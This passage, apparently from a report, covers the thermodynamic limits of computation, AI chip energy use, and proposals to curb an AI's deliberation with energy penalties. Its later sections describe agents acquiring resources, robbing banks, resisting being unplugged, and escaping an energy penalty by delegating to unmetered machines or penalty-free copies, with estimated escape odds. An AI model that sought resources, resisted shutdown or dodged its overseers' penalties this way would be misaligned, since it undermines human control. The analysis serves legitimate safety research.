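Here t′ is the duration of a step, τᵣ describes how quickly the circuit settles, and τₑ how slowly it leaks. The sum is smallest when t′ = √(τᵣτₑ). If τᵣ is a picosecond and τₑ is 100 microseconds, the best duration is 10 nanoseconds, and each step loses 0.02% of the signal energy. Steps ten times longer lose five times as much. Reducing the minimum loss tenfold would require a τₑ/τᵣ ratio a hundred times larger.

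Once leaky devices run at the speed that uses the least energy per step, running them more slowly or adding hardware doesn't reduce that energy further, and total energy is again proportional to the number of steps. Energy is therefore a better measure of deliberation on leaky hardware than on ideal hardware.

Errors have a similar effect if they occur at a constant rate per second, since slower steps then collect more of them. Frank shows that thermal noise alone is not a serious obstacle, because raising the signal energy makes the resulting errors exponentially rarer. At about 40 kT, roughly one signal in 10¹⁷ is wrong, and a reversible device can recover nearly all of that energy. Other faults, such as radioactive decay inside the machine, do not become rarer as the signal energy rises. Earley points out that these faults occur throughout the volume while the heat from repairing them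 leaves through the surface, so beyond some size a reversible machine returns to the ordinary scaling. Earley also expects keeping devices in step with one another to be a significant and perhaps "even prohibitive" burden.

A reversible machine must also start in a known state. If each memory bit has one chance in a thousand of starting wrong, it has 0.011 bits of entropy, and correcting it takes at least 0.008 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for blanking a completely random bit. In both cases the total energy is proportional to the size of the memory, so a larger machine needs more energy before its first step.

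Building the devices takes energy too. If each one takes an energy b, the total becomes εM²/(Nt) + bN. This is smallest with M√(ε/bt) devices, and the minimum is

E = 2M√(εb/t)

For the 10¹⁵ steps in 12 days, with b at one microjoule, the total energy is lowest with 32 devices, at 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ joules. A million devices would lose only 10⁻⁹ joules while running but take one joule to build. With construction included, the total is proportional to the number of steps. Taking longer still saves energy, but less than it would without construction, since taking a hundred times as long cuts the total by only nine tenths. An agent that found the devices already built, or reused them for many tasks, would avoid most of the construction energy.

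Engineers are still far from these limits. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories simulated a reversible circuit that lost 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per device per cycle, according to Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*. A conventional circuit made by the same process would have lost more than 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The reversible circuit's loss is still about 700 times the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) proposes to avoid the tradeoff between speed and energy by letting a device's momentum carry it from one state to the next.

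### Why a refrigerator does not help

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 3 kelvin releases a hundredth of the heat that it does at 300 kelvin. On a planet at 300 kelvin, however, a refrigerator has to pump that heat out. Heat Q at temperature T_cold carries entropy Q/T_cold. The refrigerator must release at least as much entropy into the warm surroundings, which means releasing heat of at least Q × T_warm/T_cold. The difference between the two amounts of heat is the work it needs:

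work ≥ Q(T_warm/T_cold − 1)

| Temperature of the memory | Heat from erasing a random bit | Least work for the refrigerator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J | 0 | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 30 K | 2.87 × 10⁻²² J | 2.58 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 3 K | 2.87 × 10⁻²³ J | 2.84 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J |

Even a perfect refrigerator leaves the minimum total energy for erasure and cooling unchanged, and real ones need more work. Cooling can still make a machine more reliable or reduce its resistance, but only colder surroundings can lower that minimum. At the minimum, a battery-powered machine outdoors could erase 11% more bits per joule at 270 kelvin than at 300.

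### Waiting for a colder universe

The coldest surroundings of all lie in the future. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used this to explain why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the dormancy of some animals in hot seasons, runs as follows:

1. Almost any goal that an advanced civilization might have benefits from more computation.
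2. Reversible computing avoids most erasures but not all of them, because the civilization still has to correct errors and prepare blank memory.
3. Each erasure takes at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the coldest place to put the heat. In the long run this is the cosmic background radiation, which fills all of space.
4. The background is now at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, it will cool to a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years.
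5. A joule saved until then will erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today.
6. A civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore gather resources early, use very little energy and wait.

By this calculation, the Earth's mass, converted to energy in the far future, would power more computation than the observable universe could today.

After the wait, a civilization would still get more computation from its energy by using it slowly. Using energy warms the civilization, and as long as it is much warmer than its surroundings, its temperature is proportional to the fourth root of its power. Using the same store of energy at a ten-thousandth of the power would therefore lower its temperature to a tenth and allow ten times as many erasures. The final temperature of the surroundings limits this gain.

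Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the fifth step. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else, and they argue that it can go into anything not yet in equilibrium, not only into the background radiation. The scarce resource is then negentropy, the gap between matter's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. Erasing one bit of memory uses up one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

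Their example uses two bodies at different temperatures. An ideal heat engine runs on the heat flowing from the hot body to the cold one, and its work drives a device that moves entropy from the memory into the cold body until the two temperatures are equal. If the bodies start at 400 and 100 kelvin and each takes one joule to warm by one kelvin, they end at 250 kelvin. Their total entropy rises by 0.45 joules per kelvin, enough to erase 4.7 × 10²² random bits. This number does not depend on the temperature of the background, so waiting for the background to cool would not increase it.

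Bennett and colleagues agree that a civilization would benefit from waiting once it had used up every such difference. Suppose it has one body left, at the same temperature as the background, and the background then becomes a thousand times colder. If the civilization waits until the cooling ends and runs its heat engine once, it can erase about 41,000 times as many bits as it would by running the engine in a thousand equal stages, each time a small temperature difference appeared. This is because the yield of each stage depends on the square of the temperature difference.

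Even then, instead of waiting, the civilization could build an insulated box around some of the background radiation and use the contents as another body to put entropy into. It could repeat this as long as it had matter for more boxes. The falling temperature is therefore first a reason to seize as much of the universe as possible, including the parts already in equilibrium, and only then a reason to sleep.

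The reply is convincing about the present universe, which is full of hot stars and cold space. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that a civilization could use other ordered resources to erase information, but they assumed that making a reservoir of them would usually take work. Their calculation holds for a machine that has a store of pure work, such as a battery, and only one place to put its heat. The far future remains uncertain because both sides treat the background as an unlimited heat bath and leave out some effects of the expansion of space.

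### Charges that would remove the rewards for size and patience

An agent can stay within an energy budget by thinking less, as the designer intended. It can also do the same amount of thinking by using more machines, running more slowly, or operating somewhere colder. An agent scored with a plain energy penalty can therefore raise its score by acquiring hardware.

Charging for time as well does not solve this by itself, because the agent could use an enormous number of devices for a short time. A one-off charge per device does not either, because the agent could use a few devices for centuries. What works in the ideal model is a charge for their product, the number of device-seconds H = Nt. With λ per joule and μ per device-second, the total charge is

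λεM²/H + μH ≥ 2M√(λμε)

The agent's total charge is smallest when H = M√(λε/μ), and this minimum is proportional to the number of steps. If the task value is at most 1, λ is one millionth per joule, μ is 10⁻¹⁵ per device-second and ε is 10⁻²⁷ joule-seconds, the charge is smallest at a billion steps per second per device. Beyond 5 × 10²³ steps, even this minimum charge exceeds the largest possible task value. Without the charge for device time, μ, the number of steps would have no maximum.

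| How the agent saves energy | Added charge that would stop it |
|---|---|
| Running more slowly or on more devices | Device-seconds |
| Storing results or random bits to avoid or postpone erasing them | Memory, per bit and per second |
| Waiting for colder surroundings | Time from when the task is set |
| Moving to colder surroundings | Entropy released (heat divided by temperature) in place of energy |

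Penalizing device-seconds also makes the penalty less sensitive to better hardware. If a new design reduces ε to a ten-thousandth of its previous value, the agent can take a hundred times as many steps for the same penalty, rather than ten thousand times as many. But the designer has to count every device that computes for the agent, including rented ones.

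## How much energy AI hardware uses and how far it is from the limit (1946–2026)

The chips that run today's AI systems use tens of millions of times as much energy per operation as the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. This waste makes energy a better measure of deliberation in one way, because every step adds to the measured energy use. But the waste differs between chips and falls from year to year.

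### Energy per operation since 1946

ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, performed a few hundred calculations per second, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). It drew about 150,000 watts, according to Motherboard's *Reimagining Moore's Law as an Energy Consumption Black Hole*. At 300 calculations per second, each used 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram person one metre.

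In *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, Koomey (2010) compared computers by dividing their speed at full load by their measured electricity use. Some of the measurements came from old machines in computer archives. Between 1946 and 2009, the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years, a total increase of about 700 billion times. The changes that made computers faster also made them more efficient, since a smaller transistor moves fewer electrons over a shorter distance.

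After 2000, the pace slowed to one doubling every 2.6 years, according to Koomey's reanalysis of the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, in which engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors.

AI chips have improved slightly faster than that. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the best ones double their operations per joule every two years. Rahman works at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, which still reported 40% a year in *AI energy use* in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD claims its 2026 rack-scale AI solution is 4X more energy efficient*, the chipmaker AMD reports a fourfold gain in two years for its own products, about twice what the trend predicts.

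The table gives figures in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for chips made by NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI hardware. Each figure is the chip's maximum power divided by the speed NVIDIA lists for dense calculations, in which the chip cannot save time by skipping zeros. NVIDIA gives no power per chip for Rubin, the newest, but states that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 of them. The last row therefore divides the whole site's power, including cooling, among its chips.

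| Chip | Maximum power | Energy per 8-bit operation | Energy per 4-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 350 fJ | – |
| Blackwell | 1,200 W | 240 fJ | 120 fJ |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | 280 fJ | 93 fJ |
| Rubin, whole site | 2,500 W per chip | 143 fJ | 71 fJ |

Newer chips do not always use less energy for the same operation. At these ratings, Blackwell Ultra uses more energy than Blackwell for an 8-bit operation, because NVIDIA raised the power limit but increased only the 4-bit speed. All the figures assume the chip is never idle, which is rarely true when it runs real programs.

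### The gap to the Landauer limit

To compare a chip with the Landauer limit, we need to know how many bits an operation erases. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give a starting point by counting transistors. (CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all computer chips.) A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, or about 300 transistors. In practical devices only about a tenth of these switch at a time, which gives about 30 switches per operation. Ho and colleagues put the range at 30 to 3,000 to allow for control circuits and other overheads.

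If every switch erases one random bit, the Landauer minimum for the operation is between 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ and 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at 300 kelvin. Blackwell Ultra uses 93 femtojoules, which is 1.1 million times the lower figure and 11,000 times the higher one. An ideal device that did the whole multiplication in one step would have an even lower minimum, because its two inputs together hold at most 8 bits and it could not erase more than that. Blackwell Ultra uses at least 4 million times the minimum energy needed to erase 8 bits.

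The next table shows what one kilowatt-hour can do.

| Machine | Energy per operation | Operations per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | about 500 J | about 7,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ J | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rubin site, 4-bit | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Erasing fair bits at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

For every 4-bit operation at a Rubin site, the same energy could erase 25 million bits at the limit.

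The gap is so wide that an agent on ordinary hardware would gain little from the loopholes in Landauer's minimum. Even at 3,000 erasures per operation, the minimum is only about a ten-thousandth of the energy that Blackwell Ultra uses. Writing the search as a reversible program would not help either, because an ordinary chip wastes the energy in its wires whatever program it runs. The reversible search of a million plans runs the scoring program four times per plan, so on such a chip it would use about four times as much energy as the ordinary search.

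Brains also use far more energy than the limit requires, but how much more efficient they could be is disputed. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit because neurons must pump thousands of ions before they can fire again. The reply estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 100 femtojoules each, which is close to Blackwell Ultra's figure for a much simpler operation. Making the brain a million times more efficient would leave only 10⁻¹⁹ joules per synaptic operation, about 35 times the Landauer limit, and the reply argues that this is too little for reliable irreversible hardware to do the same job. It says reversible hardware might manage with so little, but predicts enormous sacrifices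 in size or resistance to errors. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to use the limit for reversible or irreversible hardware. Wolpert and colleagues agree that brains run orders of magnitude above Landauer's bound, whereas ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, decode genetic information at within about ten times the bound.

### Where the energy goes

Stochastic thermodynamics gives general reasons why a fast, clocked machine must exceed Landauer's minimum, but most of the waste in a chip comes simply from charging and draining its wires. The chip sends a 1 by connecting a wire to the power supply, which fills it with charge, and sends a 0 by draining that charge to ground. Each cycle turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage.

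Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor, with a capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that length once loses 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. If an operation charges and discharges 3,000 such wires, it loses 71 femtojoules, which is roughly what the newest chips use. An operation therefore uses tens of millions of times the limit because it involves thousands of wires, each of which loses thousands of times the limit.

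Longer journeys take more energy. The table gives approximate values that Ho and colleagues collected for modern processors.

| Event | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from one transistor in the time it takes to switch | 0.001 fJ | 350 |
| Switching one gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation | 150 fJ | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 fJ | 210 million |
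| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 fJ | 1.7 billion |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes 80,000 femtojoules, the same energy as 530 operations on it. A program that keeps fetching new numbers can therefore use hundreds of times as much energy as one that does the same number of operations on numbers already on the chip.

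At the leakage rate in the table, the 80 billion transistors in an H100 would leak 520 watts, most of the chip's 700. But Ho and colleagues cite measurements of a newer transistor design, the FinFET, that imply a total of about a hundredth of a watt.

AI chips account for less than half of a data centre's power. For each watt that the chips draw at peak load, Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of the servers draw 0.53 watts, the equipment that connects the servers draws 0.21 watts, and cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply take another 0.70 watts. Energy measured for the whole data centre would therefore be 2.44 times the energy measured at the chips. A large part of that factor depends on the building. For example, air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two.

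### How much further conventional chips can improve

Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient CMOS chips could ever become. They added up the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging wires, and gave each quantity a range that future engineers might reach:

- A reliable switch needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because thermal noise would too often flip a weaker one.
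- The wire for each transistor could shrink from 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190, and its capacitance per metre could fall by up to a factor of ten.
- The voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. In theory, transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but one that is on would then carry only about four times as much current as one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the gain.

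Random sampling from these ranges gave a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per operation. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, and one standard deviation is a factor of five either way. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years. Reaching a limit five times lower or higher would take 11 or 21 years.

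Rubin allows a rough check on progress since then. A Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. If its chips draw the share of site power that Epoch AI estimated from the earlier Blackwell systems, the chips alone perform 3.9 × 10¹² operations per joule, 2.8 times as many as the H100. The trend of 40% a year would have produced a 3.8-fold improvement over the four years between the two chips. By this measure, about a 75-fold improvement remains possible.

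The same calculation for 4-bit operations leaves a gap of about a factor of 140. The two results differ because Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit operation would use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, but on Rubin it uses only about nine times as much. Nothing so far suggests that the estimated limit is too low.

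A chip at that limit would still use as much energy per operation as erasing 74,000 bits at the Landauer limit, so an energy meter would still register every step. However, Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only chips that discard the charge in their wires, and explicitly excludes designs that recover it.

### A chip that reuses some of its energy

Vaire Computing, a London company, has built such a chip. Earley co-founded the company, and Frank is a scientist there. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes the test chip, Ice River, which combines reversible logic with a power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually. This keeps the wire's voltage close to the supply's, so little energy turns into heat. When the voltage falls, the charge flows back into a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. According to Frank,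 Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a supply of this kind on the chip itself.

In a test in August 2025, the chip drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports the ratio of the energy lost with an ordinary supply to the energy lost with the resonator. This ratio, called the recovery factor, was 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, which correspond to savings of 29% and 44%. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reports that simulations had predicted a saving of 50%.

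Conventional AI chips improve by a factor of about 1.41 each year, so the result matters more as evidence that the method works in ordinary silicon than for its size, especially as Earley told Clarke that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimized. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Gradual charging is slow, and using more chips to make up for it raises the price. Vaire planned a second chip with better logic, but its website, which lists press coverage up to September 2026, gives no new measurements.

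If energy-recovering chips succeed, they will weaken the link between energy and computation that holds on ordinary hardware. For the same energy penalty, an agent could take 41% more steps on a chip with a recovery factor of 1.41, and 100 times as many on a chip with a factor of 100.

### The same work with different amounts of energy

On current AI hardware, the energy that the same computation uses depends on at least four things.

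Chip generation has the largest documented effect. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's measurement that Rubin systems do up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra systems when they run AI agents. This is a manufacturer's best case. With Epoch AI's overheads added, a Blackwell Ultra site uses about 230 femtojoules per 4-bit operation and a Rubin site 71, so peak arithmetic per joule has improved only about threefold. The rest of the gain must come from using less energy on everything else, such as moving data and waiting for it. In the slot machine example, a fee 30 times smaller would increase the average player's purchase from five tickets to 27.

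The length of the numbers also matters. A language model performs about the same number of multiplications whether it stores its numbers in 16 bits or four. The table applies NVIDIA's speeds for a 100-megawatt Rubin site to four number formats.

| Number format | Energy per operation | Relative to 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (19 bits) | 1,250 fJ | 17.5 |
| 16-bit | 625 fJ | 8.8 |
| 8-bit | 143 fJ | 2 |
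| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 71 fJ | 1 |

According to NVIDIA, its 4-bit format often comes within 1% of the accuracy of an 8-bit one. A designer could count a calculation with shorter numbers as less computation, even though the agent would compare the same plans and usually reach the same conclusions.

Batch size is the number of requests that a chip handles together. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model has to read its stored numbers from memory, and a server can read each number once and use it for every request in the batch. In Ho and colleagues' energy figures, reading one 16-bit number takes 80 picojoules, and using it for one request takes 0.3. A request that runs alone therefore uses 80.3 picojoules per number, while each of 100 requests in a batch uses 1.1. This simple model ignores the memory that each request needs for itself, so the real difference is smaller.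 Even so, an agent's energy penalty could depend on how many other people are using the server.

The energy also depends on the data. A wire loses energy only when its value changes, so multiplying by a long run of zeros switches fewer wires than multiplying by random numbers. An agent could in principle lower its penalty by arranging its data so that successive numbers are similar.

A designer can control some of these influences by fixing the chip, the number format and the batch size before setting the penalty. With these fixed, doubling the number of operations of the same kind roughly doubles the energy used, even if the program is reversible. The designer also has to decide which equipment's energy use to measure. If only the AI chips are measured, the agent could shift work to the server's ordinary processors. If the whole site is measured, a hot day would increase the penalty because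 cooling uses more energy.

### Energy per AI answer

An AI system uses more energy when it reasons for longer. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts a typical text query at about 0.3 watt-hours. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, a figure that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. For longer tasks, Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites estimates by the International Energy Agency and Epoch AI. The agency's figures for AI agents cover only the electricity that the AI chips use.

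| Request | Energy |
|---|---|
| Typical text query | 0.3 Wh |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh |
| Standard request to an AI agent, chips only | 1.1 Wh |
| Query with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 Wh |
| Query with 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh |
| Request to an AI agent with reasoning, chips only | 50 Wh |

Reasoning multiplies the energy of an agent's request by about 45, a difference that a meter could easily detect even if the hardware's efficiency varied severalfold. But the choice of model can matter just as much. Tech Newsday's *AI workloads driving surge in data centre electricity use, report finds* gives a range of 114 to 6,706 joules (0.03 to 1.9 watt-hours) for a single response, with simpler models at the lower end. A 59-fold difference in energy between two responses could therefore mean that one system did more reasoning or only that it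 used a larger model.

Everyday use falls far short of a chip's peak efficiency. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's response takes about 100 trillion calculations. At 0.6 watt-hours (2,160 joules) per response, each calculation takes 22 picojoules, about 300 times as much as a 4-bit operation at a Rubin site running at full speed. The difference comes partly from the energy used to develop the model and partly from older chips, longer number formats and time spent waiting for data, none of which is related to how thorough the model's reasoning was.

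The earlier example of an energy penalty set λ at one millionth per joule and the largest possible task value at 1. At that rate, counting only the energy used by the chips, a standard request would reduce the agent's score by 0.004 and a request with reasoning would reduce it by 0.18. Five requests with reasoning would subtract 0.9, most of the task's value, so the penalty would give the agent a strong reason to stop. A query with a 75,000-word document would reduce the score by 0.14, even if the agent read the document once and answered in a single sentence.

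## Proposals to limit an AI's deliberation by charging for energy (2008–2026)

An agent with a limited supply of energy already has a reason to use it sparingly. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless their designers explicitly counteract this. A transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Having more of these makes almost any goal easier to achieve.

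*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) predicts that rational systems will try to make "every joule of energy" count. Its example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot has a strong reason to look for a better search algorithm early, because finding one takes effort once but helps in every later game. The paper also gives a rule for dividing resources, the resource balance principle, which says that the last unit given to each part of the system should add the same amount to expected utility. If one more joule would add more expected wins when used for choosing moves than when used for the robot's sensors, the robot should shift energy from the sensors to choosing moves.

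When energy is scarce, an agent that spends a joule gives up whatever that joule could have achieved elsewhere. An energy penalty has a similar effect. An agent can relieve scarcity by acquiring more energy, which is why Omohundro expects the chess robot to break into computers and rob banks, but a penalty of λ per joule stays the same however much energy the agent owns.

An agent can use less energy without thinking less. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists reversible computation among the results of the drive towards efficiency, along with adiabatic action, which changes physical systems so gently that little energy is lost. An agent that can redesign its hardware could respond to a price on energy by adopting these methods.

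### One more erg

LessWrong's page on mild optimization, first written for the website Arbital, argues that even the goal of painting one car pink can lead an agent to use all the energy it can reach. If one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule) always makes success slightly more likely, the agent never has a reason to stop.

An energy penalty does create a stopping point. Suppose that after the agent has used E joules on painting and checking, the chance that no car is pink is 1/E. At a billion joules, one more erg still reduces this chance by 10⁻²⁵, and an agent without a penalty would use it. With success worth 1 and λ at one millionth per joule, the agent maximizes

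1 − 1/E − λE

After E joules, the next joule reduces the chance of failure by about 1/E², which drops below one millionth at 1,000 joules. The agent stops there, with a 0.1% chance of failure.

An AI could avoid hard searching by building a second AI to do it, which LessWrong compares to a very intelligent person getting lazy and building an AI to do the work. LessWrong would not count this as mild, although building a second AI that is itself mild might be acceptable. But it is hard to define what counts as a second AI, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a chosen state, and many systems fall between a thermostat and a complete AI.

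According to LessWrong, the most important property for a mild agent is reflective stability, which means that the agent has no reason to turn itself into a maximizer. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success lacks this property, since becoming a maximizer would probably meet the threshold. LessWrong cites some progress with the quantilizer, a design that picks at random from the best plans, such as the top 1%, instead of searching for the best one.

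### Charging an agent for thinking

Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* starts from the fact that an embedded agent's thinking is part of the world it acts on, for instance as a process on a chip. The agent's utility function can therefore penalize that process. An agent that maximizes such a function has to weigh the benefit of comparing more plans against the penalty for doing so.

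The proposal compares this limit on deliberation to limits in biology. Thinking uses resources, so being smarter doesn't always help an animal. People often settle for a good enough option, and in experiments they trade off mental effort against physical pain.

Kinniment mostly considers penalizing the computation an agent uses to choose between actions, and names energy use as a broader measure that would also penalize thinking. Engineers can already penalize computation in neural networks. In Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, one of a network's outputs sets the probability that it continues computing, and training penalizes the network for running longer.

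Kinniment models the idea with the slot machine from the first section, where tickets stand for plans and c is the penalty for evaluating one. The agent stops once its best plan is worth more than 1 − √(2c). It never loses that plan, so the expected gain from another draw never rises, and a draw that is not worthwhile now will not become worthwhile. Each draw has a probability of √(2c) of exceeding the threshold, so the search takes 1/√(2c) draws on average.

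If c is more than 0.5, evaluating even one plan is not worthwhile. Otherwise, the total penalty averages c/√(2c), or √(c/2), and the accepted plan's value falls short of the maximum of 1 by the same amount on average. With c at 0.02, the agent on average incurs 0.1 in penalties and accepts a plan with a value of 0.9.

Kinniment suggests that the design might be reflectively stable because this agent is still an ordinary expected utility maximizer. It would lower its expected utility by replacing itself with a machine that searched harder, as long as the penalty also covered the new machine.

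A penalty could also lead an agent to switch itself off. Kinniment describes an agent that solves a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and may go back to check its answers. Eventually the penalty for more checking would exceed any possible gain, and the agent does best to stop computing. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, it does best to give up immediately. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, resists being unplugged because there are always more games to win.

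### What more efficient hardware does to the stopping rule

More efficient hardware lowers c, because c is λ multiplied by the energy used to evaluate one plan. λ stays at one millionth per joule throughout the table. The last row is for an ordinary machine that operates at the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin and erases a million random bits per plan.

| Energy per plan | c | Stops once the best plan exceeds | Plans evaluated on average | Total energy on average |
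|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 J | 0.01 | 0.86 | 7 | 71,000 J |
| 100 J | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 71 | 7,100 J |
| 1 J | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 707 | 707 J |
| 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.9999999999 | 13 billion | 0.00004 J |

If hardware became 100 times more efficient, which would take about 14 years at the current rate of improvement in AI chips, the agent could evaluate ten times as many plans with a tenth of the energy. Someone who measured only its electricity use would wrongly conclude that it was deliberating less.

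As c approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, the number of plans searched grows without limit, and the total energy approaches zero. A reversible machine can search a million plans and erase only a 20-bit answer, so c has no physical minimum on such a machine.

Total energy falls in this example because no plan can be worth more than 1. Kinniment's general rule, to stop when c exceeds the expected gain from one more draw, gives different results if some plans score far higher than the rest. The next table compares results at c = 0.01 and c = 0.0001 for three distributions of plan values.

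| Distribution of values | Plans at c = 0.01 | Plans at c = 0.0001 | Change in total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 1 | 7 | 71 | Falls to a tenth |
| Chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/x² (for x above 1) | 10,000 | 100 million | Rises a hundredfold |

In the last case, a few plans have enormous scores, as they might if they exploited a glitch in the scoring. Mildness matters most in this case, where the number of plans grows with the square of the hardware's efficiency.

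An agent that follows this rule under an energy penalty behaves like a quantilizer, because it draws plans until one exceeds its threshold and so ends up with a random plan from those above it. If the plans' values are evenly spread, these are the top 14% of plans when c is 0.01 and the top 1.4% when c is 0.0001. The designer of a quantilizer sets this percentage directly, but under an energy penalty it shrinks as hardware becomes more efficient.

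### Whether a weak penalty can protect itself

A reader of Kinniment's post asked what would stop the agent from building a copy of itself without the penalty. Omohundro had raised a similar problem in the 2008 talk, saying that a system averse to changing its own code might build proxy agents to run the changed code, because "there are a million ways to get around constraints."

Kinniment replied that any penalty simple enough to write down will probably have such gaps, but that a flawed penalty might still make an agent less likely to find them. At the start, the agent has not delegated anything, so the penalty applies to every plan it evaluates. It therefore tends to take the first plan that is good enough, and most such plans may not involve delegation.

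For example, suppose plan values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best thousandth of plans, those with values above 0.999, all move the agent's computation to a machine without an energy meter.

| c | Chance of choosing an unmetered machine in one task | Chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 51% |
| 0.0001 | 7% | 99.9% |
| 0.0000005 or less | 100% | 100% |

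The protection works when the charge for thinking is high, but it weakens over time and as hardware improves. Kinniment recognizes that a constant risk per step makes escape almost certain in the long run, and that an agent that has escaped goes back to maximizing. Partial escapes are also dangerous, because each one lowers the charge for thinking and makes the next escape easier to find. The agent could then change suddenly from mild to extreme behavior. Kinniment suggests keeping the risk per step very low, limiting the number of steps or adding some other safeguard.

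The argument also depends on the agent considering plans in a fairly random order. An agent that has learned which kinds of plan score well might consider delegation first, and a short search would then offer no protection. Kinniment calls the post's specific arguments "rough and exploratory" and does not expect a straightforward version to keep real agents mild.

### Thought and action on the same meter

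A penalty on all energy use applies to action as well as deliberation, and a single value of λ may not suit both. Suppose that painting a car takes 5 million joules and evaluating a plan takes 10,000. With λ at one millionth per joule, painting alone would subtract 5 from a score that cannot exceed 1, so the agent would do nothing. If the designer divides λ by ten, painting subtracts 0.5 and becomes worthwhile. But c, the penalty for evaluating one plan, also falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so the agent now evaluates 22 plans instead of seven.

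Kinniment expects a general penalty to favor plans that are simple to carry out. This bias may be harmless, but it prevents the designer from controlling mildness separately. One remedy is to build systems in which every plan takes about the same amount of computation to carry out.

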